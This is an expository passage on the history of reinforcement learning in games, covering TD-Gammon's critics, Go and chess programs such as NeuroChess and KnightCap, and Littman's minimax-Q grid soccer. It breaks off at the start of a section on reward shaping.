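For example, if a weight is 0.40 in the champion and 0.50 in a winning challenger, it becomes 0.405. In an earlier version, a winning challenger replaced the champion. Its networks improved quickly and then became mediocre, because a few games can't reliably show which of two similar players is better, and lucky challengers kept replacing better champions. Pollack and Blair also made the test harder, requiring five wins out of six after 10,000 rounds and seven out of eight after 70,000.

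After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a free program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players Pollack and Blair evolved won about 45%. The result depended on the schedule for making the test harder. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one run produced a competitive player. They then changed the program to make the test harder only when challengers were winning more than 15% of contests, and all ten runs succeeded.

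In another experiment, the champion and challenger each played a third network instead of each other. When the third network was weak, the program learned quickly at first and then slowed. When it was strong, the program learned very slowly at first. The program learned best when the third network was a copy of the current champion. Pollack and Blair concluded that self-play helps by supplying an opponent of the right strength at every stage.

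They also thought that dice alone could not explain why backgammon suits self-play, because Monopoly has dice too, but an early advantage there tends to grow. To measure how often the lead can change in backgammon, they played out positions from their champion's games 200 times each. While the two sides were still in contact, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%, so almost every move could still affect the result. They argued that this also prevents a program from "colluding" with itself, for example by throwing alternate games, because a few bad early moves don't hand the opponent an easy win.

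Pollack and Blair's claim about TD learning became more cautious between publications. Their earlier conference paper, *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, called TD learning "non-essential" to the program's success. In 1998 they wrote that it gave some advantage but was not essential, and that their results were substantially similar to Tesauro's of 1992. They had no direct comparison, because Tesauro had not tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval.

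### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro (1998) published that comparison in the same issue of the journal, in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*. He tested his old networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each and repeated the hill-climbing experiment.

| Learning method | Hidden units | Games won against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
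| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |
| Hill-climbing, usual result | 20 | about 40% |
| Hill-climbing, best result | 20 | 45% |
| Hill-climbing, Tesauro's best result | 20 | 41% |

With 20 hidden units, TD learning was ahead by 11 to 16 percentage points. Tesauro estimated that this lead corresponded to 400 to 550 points in the human tournament rating system, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. The test slightly disadvantaged his networks, because it counted only wins and they had also learned to play for gammons.

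Tesauro suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a weighted sum of the inputs. Pubeval uses weighted sums, so a network that made good use of its hidden units should have been able to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, the network stopped improving while its weights were still very small. Small weights keep each hidden unit on the nearly straight part of its curve, where the whole network behaves like a weighted sum. Tesauro presented this as a working hypothesis and did not know why hill-climbing would have stopped there.

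His figures refute the claim that the two methods reached similar levels, and they show that TD learning made better use of its games. The 20-unit TD network trained on about 100,000 games. Hill-climbing ran for 100,000 rounds of at least two games each, so it played at least twice as many and still finished well behind. Hill-climbing used only the results of its games, while TD learning also used the changes in prediction during them. Sutton and Barto had made the same objection to any method that tries out complete policies and counts their wins.

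But Pollack and Blair were right that self-play at backgammon can teach a program a lot without TD learning. Their network started with no knowledge of strategy and came to win two games in five against a moderately good opponent. They wrote that they had used no reinforcement learning, but they had by the textbook's definition, because their program, though it had no value function, still learned from reward by trial and error to win more often.

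A later result suggests that hill-climbing performed poorly partly because of that particular method. *GP-Gammon* (2005) used genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by selection, and its best player won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. That score falls between those of Tesauro's 20-unit and 40-unit networks, though the comparison is loose because the players were structured differently.

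Both sides of the exchange studied only backgammon, so neither could show how well TD learning would work in a game less suited to it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported in 1996 that nobody had come close to repeating TD-Gammon's success in another game, which supports Pollack and Blair's emphasis on backgammon itself. Even in backgammon, according to *PureTD*, later programs mostly surpassed TD-Gammon by replacing self-play TD learning with more specialised training. GNU Backgammon, for instance, learned from databases of rollouts, which required an already strong program.

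### Atari and AlphaZero

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits TD-Gammon with inspiring research on neural networks and self-play that eventually led to well-known results on Atari games and to the Go program AlphaGo. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program combined Q-learning, a TD method, with a neural network that took the raw screen as input, much as Tesauro's first networks took the raw board. Its rewards came from score changes during play. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started from random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go from its own games, with a reward only at the end. Unlike TD-Gammon, it trained its value estimates directly on the final result and searched many moves ahead.

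## Go, chess and checkers: deterministic games and the choice of opponent

Several researchers tried to repeat TD-Gammon's success in Go, chess and othello. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, wrote of "lingering disappointment" that nobody had managed it. These games have no dice to vary the positions in self-play. Their tactics are also sharper than backgammon's, and a program usually has to search several plies ahead to score a position reliably.

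The rules still supplied a clear reward, but the researchers had to decide who the program would play against and what it would know at the start. Those choices often affected the results more than the reward did.

### Go: a result for every point

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. An average position allows about 200 moves, too many for the kind of search used in chess. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski trained neural networks to score positions and chose moves by looking only one ply ahead.

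They first copied Tesauro's method, using the 9-by-9 board on which beginners learn. The network's single output predicted Black's margin of victory. After 659,000 games of self-play, it could narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program.

To stop the network from repeating itself, they added randomness to its choice of moves. The probability of a move was proportional to e^(V/T), where V is the predicted value of the resulting position and T is a "temperature". If two moves have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the program picks the better one 73% of the time when T is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when T is 0.02. They gradually lowered T, so that play began almost at random and ended close to the network's best. In theory the randomness should be unnecessary, because the network playing White would learn to exploit any bad habit of the network playing Black, but they did not want to rely on that.

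Their main improvement was to use more of the information available at the end of a game. Chess and backgammon pieces leave the board, so the final position contains little information about how the game went. Go stones mostly stay where the players put them, and the score is a sum over the points of the board. They therefore trained the new network to predict the fate of each of the 81 points and used these predictions to evaluate the whole position.

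Suppose Black plays well in one corner and secures it, but loses the game by five points. A network that learns only from the margin will lower its evaluation of everything Black did, including the good play in the corner. If it learns from the final owner of each point on the board, its predictions for the corner go up while those for the rest of the board go down. This eases the credit-assignment problem, although the 81 results from a 9×9 board provide less information than 81 separate games because neighbouring points usually end up with the same owner.

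Schraudolph and his colleagues gave the network none of the hand-made features that Go programs normally used, but they built in some facts about the board. Swapping the colours of all the stones reversed the evaluation. The network also applied the same small grids of weights across the whole board, so what it learned about a pattern in one place applied everywhere. MENACE, with its separate boxes, had to learn each case afresh. Such a network, trained by self-play, narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games, less than a two-hundredth of the original number.

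It is unclear how much of that gain came from the richer signal, because the network's structure changed at the same time. An online review, *Nici Schraudolph's go networks*, attributes most of the gain to the pattern detectors.

### Wally and Many Faces

Self-play was still slow, because a network that starts with no knowledge of the game never plays against a skilled opponent. Schraudolph and colleagues therefore used three other programs as training partners. One moved at random, except that it never made one obviously suicidal kind of move. It played fast, and a few thousand games against it gave the networks a useful start. The others were Wally and a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go.

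If one side nearly always wins, the result is too easy to predict and the network learns little from it. Games were kept close by giving the network a handicap against Many Faces and making Wally play some of its moves at random, fewer as the network improved.

Networks trained against Wally at first learned about as fast as self-taught ones and then overtook them, whether tested against Wally or Many Faces. After about 2,000 games, however, the Wally-trained network began to overfit to Wally's way of playing and got worse against Many Faces. After another 1,000 games with Many Faces as its training partner, it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level.

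This final result may also reflect some overfitting, since Many Faces was both the last training partner and the test opponent. But the decline after 2,000 games is good evidence that the reward alone did not determine what the network learned. The reward for a win never changed, but the network was getting better at beating its earlier training partner, not the program it was tested against.

Schraudolph and his colleagues also wanted to train on records of human games, but the reward was often missing because people usually stop once they agree who has won, well before a program can score the board. They removed games that ended in early resignation and had Wally, a weak program, play out the rest, so the recorded results depended partly on Wally's moves.

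Even with better training, a single network may be poorly suited to Go. In *Temporal difference search*, Silver (2012) argued that it is hard to make one value function accurate over so many positions. His method instead used self-play from the current position to retrain the value function in a few seconds during the game.

### NeuroChess and the grandmasters' queens

Chess gives only one result per game. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (Thrun, 1995) described NeuroChess, a program that learned from a final reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For an earlier position, the training target was the network's own estimate for the position two plies later, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.98. If these estimates were consistent, a position 40 moves before a win would be worth 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. Thrun found that learning failed completely without the discount.

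The network could almost satisfy this rule by giving every position a value of 0, much like Samuel's imagined program that only counted squares. The only errors would come at the ends of games, which made up a small part of the training data. Thrun therefore made the learning rate 20 times larger for final positions.

NeuroChess began with much more knowledge than TD-Gammon's first networks. It described a position by 175 features that the computer chess researcher Hans Berliner had supplied, and it used GNU Chess's search. It also had a second network, the chess model, which Thrun trained on 120,000 expert games to predict what a position would look like two plies later.

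The model was there to help NeuroChess learn from fewer examples. Suppose a knight attacks the king and queen at once. The king has to move, and the queen is lost. A network that learns only from results needs to see many such forks before it can tell that the queen's position mattered and the number of weak pawns did not. The chess model can indicate this from one example, because changing the queen's position changes the predicted position two plies later. In mathematical terms, it supplies a slope as well as a value:

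target slope at s(t) = γ × slope of V at s(t+2) × slope of the model at s(t)

The slope measures how much the value should change if a feature of the current position changes slightly. NeuroChess adjusted its evaluation network to fit both the target values and the target slopes.

With both programs searching two plies, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU Chess, or 13%. Without the chess model, it won 239. When GNU Chess searched four plies and NeuroChess searched two, NeuroChess won only 11 of 2,400. Thrun's figures appear to be running totals during training. If so, the full version won 101 of its last 400 games at equal depth, about 25%, and was still improving. Even so, it was a weak player for its time.

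NeuroChess played openings especially poorly. In a game that Thrun published, it brought its queen to the centre of the board within three moves, which is usually a mistake because the opponent can gain time by attacking the queen. It learned to do this from grandmaster games, which supplied most of its training positions. Grandmasters usually move a queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so centralised queens were associated with winning in the database, and the network learned to value them in any position. The error disappeared when Thrun used more self-play, but training then took far longer.

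The reward was correct in all of these games. NeuroChess went wrong because it was trained on the results of good decisions about when to move the queen and almost no results of bad ones. Wiering, Patist and Mannen (2005) noted that learning by watching experts has a similar drawback, because the learner never tests the moves it would choose.

### Learning the value of a piece

Samuel fixed the value of pieces by hand because wins were too rare and too distant to learn from. Beal and Smith (1997) had a chess program learn the relative values of the pieces instead. Its evaluation function counted only material. It played against itself, with some random moves for variety, and used TD learning to make its scores predict the results.

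Baxter and colleagues report that the program had sensible values for all the pieces after about 2,000 games. In matches, these did at least as well as the values in elementary chess books, the same ones Shannon had used. In a follow-up study, Beal and Smith started from zero and learned the value of each piece on particular squares, again from self-play alone.

In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, Smith (1999) deliberately avoided expert opponents and game records in order to develop a method for problems where no expertise exists. The method also worked in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess that has no standard set of piece values. These are more convincing tests of learning from reward than NeuroChess, although the programs had only a few things to learn.

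The method did not need deep search during training, but it failed when the moves were entirely random. An extra queen hardly helps a player who moves at random, so the results of such games contain little information about a queen's value. Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009) note in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* the related difficulty that a chess program with a crude evaluation function and no search seldom finds checkmate, so most of its games are draws. Random play was more useful in Go, where each finished game gives a result for every point on the board.

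### TDLeaf(λ)

Beal and Smith's method was essentially the one that Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver developed independently for their chess program KnightCap and called TDLeaf(λ). It adapts TD(λ) to programs that choose moves by minimax search.

The positions at the ends of the lines that a search examines are called leaves. Minimax gives the current position the score of one leaf, the one the program would reach if both sides played their best moves. This line of best play is the principal variation, and TDLeaf(λ) corrects the score of the leaf at its end.

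Suppose, using invented numbers, that KnightCap scores a position by its material lead, counted in pawns, plus 0.2 if it has castled. Material is level and it has not castled. It compares two moves. It can castle, which brings a rook into position to attack a pawn, or take a different pawn with a knight. The opponent has two replies to each. KnightCap plays out any remaining captures before it scores the leaf.

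| KnightCap's move | Opponent's reply | Material | Castled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castles | Defends the pawn | 0 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Castles | Ignores the attack | +1 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Knight takes pawn | Recaptures | −3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Knight takes pawn | Does not recapture | +1 | 0 | +1.0 |

The opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so castling is worth +0.2 and taking the pawn is worth −3.0. KnightCap castles, and the principal leaf is the position after the opponent defends the pawn.

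On each later turn, KnightCap searches again and finds a new principal leaf. The temporal difference is the change in score from one of these leaves to the next:

d(t) = J(leaf t+1) − J(leaf t)

where J is the evaluation function. After the game, each weight changes by

Δw = α Σ ∇J(leaf t) [ d(t) + λd(t+1) + λ²d(t+2) + … ]

where the sum runs over all of KnightCap's turns, and the actual result of the game replaces the last score. For a weighted sum, ∇J is simply the value of each feature at the leaf.

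Suppose the opponent defends the pawn as expected and the next two searches return −0.3 and −0.5. The differences are −0.5 and −0.2. If λ is 0.7, α is 0.1 and the score does not change after that, the first turn's correction to the castling weight is

0.1 × 1 × [ −0.5 + 0.7 × (−0.2) ] = −0.064

The weight falls from 0.2 to 0.136, before KnightCap adds the corrections from its other turns. Ordinary TD learning would have used the features of the position on the board, where KnightCap had not yet castled. This turn would then not have changed the castling weight, even though the +0.2 score came entirely from it. Samuel's program, as Veness and colleagues describe it, also took its target from the next search, but it moved the direct score of the position on the board toward that target.

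### KnightCap on the Internet

KnightCap's reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program scored positions in pawns, so it converted each score J to the same range with tanh(βJ). A lead of one pawn became 0.25, and a lead of 12 pawns became about 0.996. Gaining another pawn when already a queen ahead therefore caused almost no learning.

Baxter and colleagues gave KnightCap starting values of 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, and set all its other weights to zero. It then played fast games against people and programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. In its first 25 games, with learning switched off, it earned a rating of about 1650, the level of a reasonable club player. Because it could search, it made no simple tactical errors, but its evaluation took no account of position.

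With learning switched on, its rating rose to about 2150 in 308 games over three days, a level comparable with human masters. A companion paper, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, gives 2100, but the ratings had a standard deviation of about 50, so the discrepancy matters little. Veness and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a player with a 500-point advantage wins about 95% of games. Two repetitions reached a similar level, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory.

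The learned weights were slightly better than a hand-coded set, by perhaps 50 to 100 points. But faster programs that searched more deeply still beat KnightCap easily. Baxter and his colleagues doubted that a better evaluation function could fix this, because it would have to recognise tactics without searching for them.

KnightCap also had to avoid learning from its opponents' mistakes. In the tree above, if the opponent had ignored the attack on the pawn, the next search would have returned about +1.2. The rise of 1.0 would have suggested that KnightCap had undervalued its position, when the opponent had actually blundered. The program therefore set every positive difference to zero unless it had predicted the opponent's move. Samuel had made his program more cautious about positive changes for the same reason. In give-away checkers, Osman and Mańdziuk got their most promising results when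 their program learned from games it had not won and from strong opponents.

Three further experiments help to separate the reasons for KnightCap's progress. In one, it learned from the scores of the positions on the board instead of those of the principal leaves. In another, every weight, including those for the queen and the positional features, started at the value of a pawn. In the third, it played only against itself.

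| Starting weights | Opponents | Positions corrected | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values, others zero | Online players | Principal leaves | 308 | Rating rose from 1650 to 2150 |
| Piece values, others zero | Online players | On the board | 300 | Rating rose by 200 |
| All equal to a pawn | Online players | Principal leaves | Over 1,000 | Rating rose from 1250 to 1550 |
| Piece values, others zero | Itself | Principal leaves | 600 | Scored 11% against the version trained online |

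The reward was the same in all four. Starting knowledge mattered, since even in the best of three attempts, the program with equal weights was still below KnightCap's original starting level after 1,000 games. But this experiment does not measure the contribution of the piece values alone. Equal weights also gave hundreds of positional features the wrong values, such as treating a doubled pawn as worth an extra pawn, and KnightCap had to correct those too.

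Unlike Samuel's fixed term, the piece values were a starting point that KnightCap could change if they led to losses, except for the pawn's value, which served as the unit. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put such knowledge in the initial value function instead of the reward.

### Why the online opponents helped

The self-play experiment is the clearest evidence on the choice of opponent because it used the same reward, method and starting weights as the main experiment. The self-taught program did poorly despite playing nearly twice as many games, which Baxter and his colleagues attributed partly to the lack of dice. The program always chose moves in the same way, so many of its games were alike. It also had only piece values to guide it, so its games looked nothing like those between people of similar strength.

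A good opponent also does some of the learner's exploring. Stronger players steered KnightCap into positions that it misjudged and could not avoid. Self-play could also lead it to positions it misjudged, but these were less likely to be ones a strong opponent would aim for.

As KnightCap improved, it also met better players on the server, because most people there prefer opponents near their own strength. This unplanned advantage had much the same effect that Pollack and Blair had attributed to self-play in backgammon. Opponents who are much too strong can make the reward useless. Baxter and his colleagues pointed out that a chess program that searched only one ply would lose nearly every game to reasonable players and would learn that all positions are lost.

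Beal and Smith had already used self-play successfully in chess, with random moves and far fewer weights. In *KnightCap*, an earlier account of their program, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver accepted random moves as another solution but preferred playing on the Internet because opponents' moves carry more information.

A decade later, Veness and colleagues got much better results from self-play by changing the learning method. They argued that TDLeaf(λ) depends on how well both sides play, because it corrects a score toward what the search finds after a move and a reply have been played in the game. If either move is bad, the correction is misleading. TDLeaf(λ) also learns from only one leaf of each search tree.

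Their method, TreeStrap, corrects the direct score of each position inside the tree toward its score from that same search. In the example above, KnightCap is a pawn ahead immediately after its knight takes the pawn, so the direct score is +1.0, but the search scores the position at −3.0. TreeStrap learns from this difference even though KnightCap never plays the move, while TDLeaf(λ) learns nothing from it.

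Veness and his colleagues compared the methods in a chess program called Meep, which had 1,812 hand-designed features with small random initial weights. It trained only by self-play, with a small opening book to vary the games. The ratings below apply only within their tournament, so they can't be compared with human ratings.

| Training method | Best rating |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| TDLeaf(λ) | 1068 |
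| TreeStrap with simple minimax search | 1807 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta search | 2157 |

Meep, trained without expert piece values or human opponents, played at master level in separate online games against people. The comparison suggests that much of KnightCap's need for good opponents came from the way TDLeaf(λ) learned, and that a program can learn chess through self-play if the games vary enough and it learns from more of each search.

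### Chinook's weights

KnightCap's learned weights beat its hand-coded ones, but Chinook was a harder test. It was the man-machine world champion at checkers, and its developers had spent five years adjusting its weights by hand. In 1990 they had tried to automate the job by adjusting the weights to match experts' moves, a method taken from the chess program Deep Thought. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, nothing they tried produced weights as good as those they had set by hand.

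Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) returned to the problem with TD learning in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*. Many developers doubted that learned weights could compete with the best hand-tuned ones, and TD-Gammon was the only world-class program in which TD learning had proved effective. Schaeffer et al. found that the learned weights could compete with the results of those five years of work.

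People still supplied some of the most important values. Veness and colleagues report that the Chinook experiments used TDLeaf and fixed the values of an ordinary checker and a king at those chosen by human experts. Samuel had fixed the same two values in 1959. The Chinook result therefore shows that a program given the piece values can learn the finer points of evaluation as well as experts can set them. Beal and Smith's chess experiments suggest that it could have learned the piece values too.

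## Littman's grid soccer: maximising reward against an opponent

In chess and Go, the choice of opponent affected how well a program learned, but the opponent can also affect which policy is best. In an MDP, the environment responds to each action with fixed probabilities, so every policy has a definite expected return. If the environment includes another player, those probabilities depend on that player's policy, and a policy that earns a high return against one opponent may earn a low return against another. The goal of maximising expected return is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the opponent. If the opponent is learning too, the best policy can change from game to game.

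*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) replaced the MDP with a model that has two decision-makers. Littman had wanted to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley. As he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he realised that Q-learning could not produce a good strategy for it, because a player must sometimes act randomly to fool the opponent.

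### Matching pennies

Littman took his standard from game theory, where the best policy is the one with the highest worst-case return, meaning its return against the opponent it does worst against. By this standard, a cautious policy that can force a draw against anyone is better than a daring one that beats some opponents heavily and loses heavily to others.

In games with alternating turns, such as chess and backgammon, some deterministic policy (one that makes a fixed choice in each state) does at least as well as any random one. This is not always true when the players move at the same time. In matching pennies, for example, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. The agent wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If it always shows heads, the opponent can show tails and win every round.

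Suppose instead that the agent shows heads with probability p. Its expected reward depends on what the opponent shows:

against heads: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

against tails: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

The agent can guarantee only the smaller of these two numbers. If p is 0.7, they are +0.4 and −0.4, so the guarantee is −0.4. The two numbers always add to zero, so the smaller one can never be positive. It reaches zero only when p is 0.5, so the policy with the best guarantee is to toss a fair coin.

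The best probabilities can be unequal. If matching on heads is worth 2 points instead of 1, the expected rewards become 3p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed expected reward is highest where the two are equal, which is +0.2 at p = 0.4. The agent shows heads less often, even though matching on heads now earns more, because it must guard against an opponent who avoids heads.

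### Markov games and minimax-Q

A two-player zero-sum Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player and a discount factor γ. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards and the opponent tries to minimise it. If the opponent has only one action in every state, the game is an MDP. If there is only one state, it is a simple game like matching pennies.

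Littman thought he was generalising the MDP. He later learned that Lloyd Shapley had published the same model in 1953 under the name "stochastic games", four years before Bellman introduced MDPs. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's the first general dynamic model of a game.

Littman's learning algorithm, minimax-Q, extends Q-learning by storing a value for each combination of the two players' actions. After each step it applies the update

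Q(s, a, o) ← Q(s, a, o) + α [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a, o)]

where V(s′) is the best return that the agent can guarantee from the next state. Q-learning would use the largest Q-value there. Minimax-Q uses

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and the sum runs over the agent's actions. The algorithm finds these probabilities by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. For each state, the problem is to choose the probabilities π(a) and a number v so as to

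maximise v

subject to Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o

with every π(a) ≥ 0 and Σ π(a) = 1

The matching-pennies calculation is a linear programme of this kind with two actions for each player.

For example, suppose Q(s, a, o) is 0.10, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The players choose a and o, receive no reward, and reach a state whose Q-values are the payoffs of the uneven coin game. V(s′) is then 0.2, so the target is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and Q(s, a, o) rises to 0.14.

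An ordinary Q-learner keeps no record of what the opponent did. If its past opponent showed heads half the time, it would value heads in that next state at (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and tails at 0. It would then always show heads, and a new opponent could take a point from it every time by showing tails. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Q-learning's assumptions that an action's value does not depend on what the other agents do and that a state's value is the largest of its action values.

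Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) gave general conditions for convergence that cover it. As with the ordinary maximum, the minimax value of a state never changes by more than the largest change in its Q-values. With γ below 1, errors therefore shrink as they pass from one state back to another. The other conditions are those for ordinary Q-learning, except that the learner has to keep trying every pair of actions in every state.

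### Soccer on twenty squares

To test the algorithm, Littman invented a form of soccer for two players on a grid of four rows and five columns. On each turn, each player chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the program carries out their choices in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets or keeps the ball. A good way to defend is therefore to stand where the attacker wants to go.

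A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal. The reward is 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, with nothing for possession or getting near the goal. After a goal, the players return to their starting squares and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

Littman gives an example in which the defender blocks the attacker's way. If the attacker always makes the same choice in that position, a clever defender can stop it indefinitely. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

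The game is small enough to store the learned values in a table. The players can occupy 20 × 19 pairs of squares and either can have the ball, which makes 760 states. Each state has 25 combinations of actions, so minimax-Q has 19,000 values to learn, compared with 3,800 for Q-learning. *Learning Team Strategies* (1998), which studied soccer with whole teams, called Littman's version "tiny". But it became a widely used early benchmark for Markov games, according to *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019).

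### Four policies and their challengers

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each method, one policy learned against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against another learner using the same method. All four explored by making a random move a fifth of the time during training.

He then stopped the learning and tested the policies for 100,000 steps against each opponent. Every step had a one-in-ten chance of ending the game as a draw, to imitate the discount factor. One opponent moved at random. Another followed simple, fixed rules for scoring and blocking that Littman wrote by hand. It beat the random player in 99.5% of completed games.

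The remaining test measured how badly each policy could lose. Littman held the policy fixed and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. Q-learning works here because a fixed opponent turns the game back into an MDP. It finds only deterministic policies, but *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) notes that such a policy is enough to play optimally in an MDP.

The table gives each policy's share of the completed games, which exclude draws.

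| Method | Training opponent | Against random play | Against hand-built rules | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% of 6,500 | 48.1% of 4,300 | 35.0% of 4,300 |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% of 7,200 | 53.7% of 5,300 | 37.5% of 4,400 |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% of 11,300 | 26.1% of 14,300 | 0.0% of 5,500 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% of 8,600 | 76.3% of 3,300 | 0.0% of 1,200 |

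The two Q-learning policies performed very differently against the hand-built player. Littman found that the one trained against another Q-learner happened to have a perfect defence against the hand-built player's rules. He thought a slightly different opponent could have reversed the results.

Neither Q-learning policy scored against its challenger. Both attacked in a fixed way, and in this game every fixed attack has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies did score, but they lost more games than they won. The game is fair, so a policy that had reached the minimax solution would win as often as it lost against the strongest opponent. Littman concluded that a million steps had not been enough. They averaged about 53 steps for each of the 19,000 values, and some situations must have come up far less often.

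Minimax-Q looks safer when judged by percentages than by goals. The minimax-Q policy trained against random play scored about 1,500 goals against its challenger and conceded about 2,800, a net loss of roughly 1,300. The Q-learning policy trained against another Q-learner scored none but conceded only 1,200. These two policies therefore did about equally well by goal difference, which is closer to what the reward measures. The other Q-learning policy was much easier to exploit, with a net loss of 5,500.

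The experiment is good evidence that a fixed attack can be stopped, but weaker evidence that minimax-Q had learned to limit its losses better than Q-learning. The challengers were also limited by their training, so a stronger one might have found weaknesses that they missed.

Littman's critics later asked why he had stopped his agents from learning before he tested them. An agent that keeps learning may not need a random policy, because it can change its habits when an opponent starts to exploit them. Littman had anticipated this objection in 1994, arguing that an opponent could deliberately lead such an agent to learn a bad policy and then take advantage of it. In his retrospective he accepted that it can be appropriate to test agents either with learning stopped or while they continue to learn. He also acknowledged that when training comes before testing, an uncooperative opponent may prevent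 the learner from experiencing much of the game and leave it unprepared for the test.

### The price of a guarantee

Minimax-Q plays the same way whether its opponent is strong or weak. If an opponent in ordinary matching pennies shows heads 80% of the time, an agent that always shows heads gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a round, while one that tosses its coin still averages zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a sacrifice of rationality, meaning that the algorithm does not look for the best response to its actual opponent.

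The same loss of reward appears in the soccer results. Littman trained one policy with Q-learning and one with minimax-Q, both against a random player. Each won more than 99% of its completed games against that player, but the Q-learning policy scored about 11,200 goals in 100,000 steps and the minimax-Q policy about 6,500. The Q-learning policy therefore earns far more reward if the opponent always moves at random.

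Minimax-Q also needs much more computation, because it solves a linear programme after every step. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013) points out that the soccer experiment required about a million of them. Games with alternating turns don't need linear programmes, since the algorithm only has to compare individual actions. Larger games with simultaneous moves need an approximate value function instead of a table, and simply putting one into minimax-Q would, according to the same paper, give "essentially none" of the usual guarantees.

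### When both players can gain

The minimax standard suits a zero-sum game because an opponent who pursues its own reward is also trying to reduce the agent's. In other games each player has a separate reward, and what is good for one may be good for both. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each steers to their own left or right. Both get 1 point if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. A driver who prepares for the worst will choose at random, which guarantees an average of 0.5. If both do this, they get past each other only half the time, but if both always steered left, each would get 1 point every time.

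Game theorists usually look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. "Both steer left" is an equilibrium, but so is "both steer right", and neither driver can tell from the definition which to choose. Partly for this reason, Shoham and colleagues criticised Nash-Q, a 1998 algorithm that updates its values from an equilibrium instead of the minimax solution. If the players need an outside way to agree on an equilibrium, it is unclear why they should use learning to coordinate.

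This approach can fail even in a game with only one stationary equilibrium (one in which the policies do not change over time). *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, gives an example with two states and γ = 0.75. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and Player 2 in state 2. Each can "keep" the game in the current state or "send" it to the other state.

| Choice | Reward to Player 1 | Reward to Player 2 |
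|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then does better by keeping, which makes Player 2 prefer to keep, and Player 1 goes back to sending, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players randomise, even though they take turns and can see everything that happens. Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 with probability 5/12.

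At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are each worth 4 to the player whose turn it is, so the Q-values don't show how often the player should choose each action. Zinkevich and his colleagues proved that another game can have exactly the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. A learner can calculate a safe policy from the correct Q-values in a zero-sum game, but they are not enough to find the equilibrium in this one.

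## Bicycles and soccer robots: rewards that taught the wrong behaviour

Littman's soccer players received a reward only when someone scored. That was enough because the field had just 20 squares, so even random moves produced goals. In larger tasks, an unskilled learner may never reach a rewarded result, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, after the way animal trainers shape behaviour by rewarding each step toward a trick.

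A simulated cyclist and a simulated soccer player from the late 1990s became the usual examples of the problem that Sutton and Barto's rule against rewarding subgoals is meant to prevent. In 1999 three researchers at Berkeley proved which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. One of them, Stuart Russell, had also begun to ask whether a machine could work out the reward from someone's behaviour, so that nobody would have to write it down.

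### The bicycle

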